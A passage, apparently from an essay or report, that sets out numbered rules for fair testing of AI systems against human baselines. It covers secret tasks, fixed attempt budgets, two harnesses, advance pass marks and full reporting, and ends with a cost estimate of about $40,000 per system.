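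3. The tasks stay secret until the test, and the developer keeps no record of them afterwards. The developer may practise on other tasks, but reports the time and money spent.
4. The system attempts each task five times within a fixed budget. The clock keeps running wherever it would for a person.
5. The tester runs everything with a simple common harness and again with the developer's own.
6. People who have not practised do the same tasks with the same instructions and controls. The tester reports how a typical person did on the whole set, as well as the best human result on each task.
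7. The tester sets a pass mark for each task in advance, then publishes every score, cost, failed run and human intervention. Any average comes with the full profile.
8. Where a task stands for part of a job, somebody who would rely on the work judges it.

Testing each system on 40 tasks, with five attempts per task in each of two harnesses, would take 400 runs. At an average of $100 a run, that would cost $40,000 per system, not counting payments to the human participants. ARC Prize's run of Astra at medium effort cost more, at $48,090.
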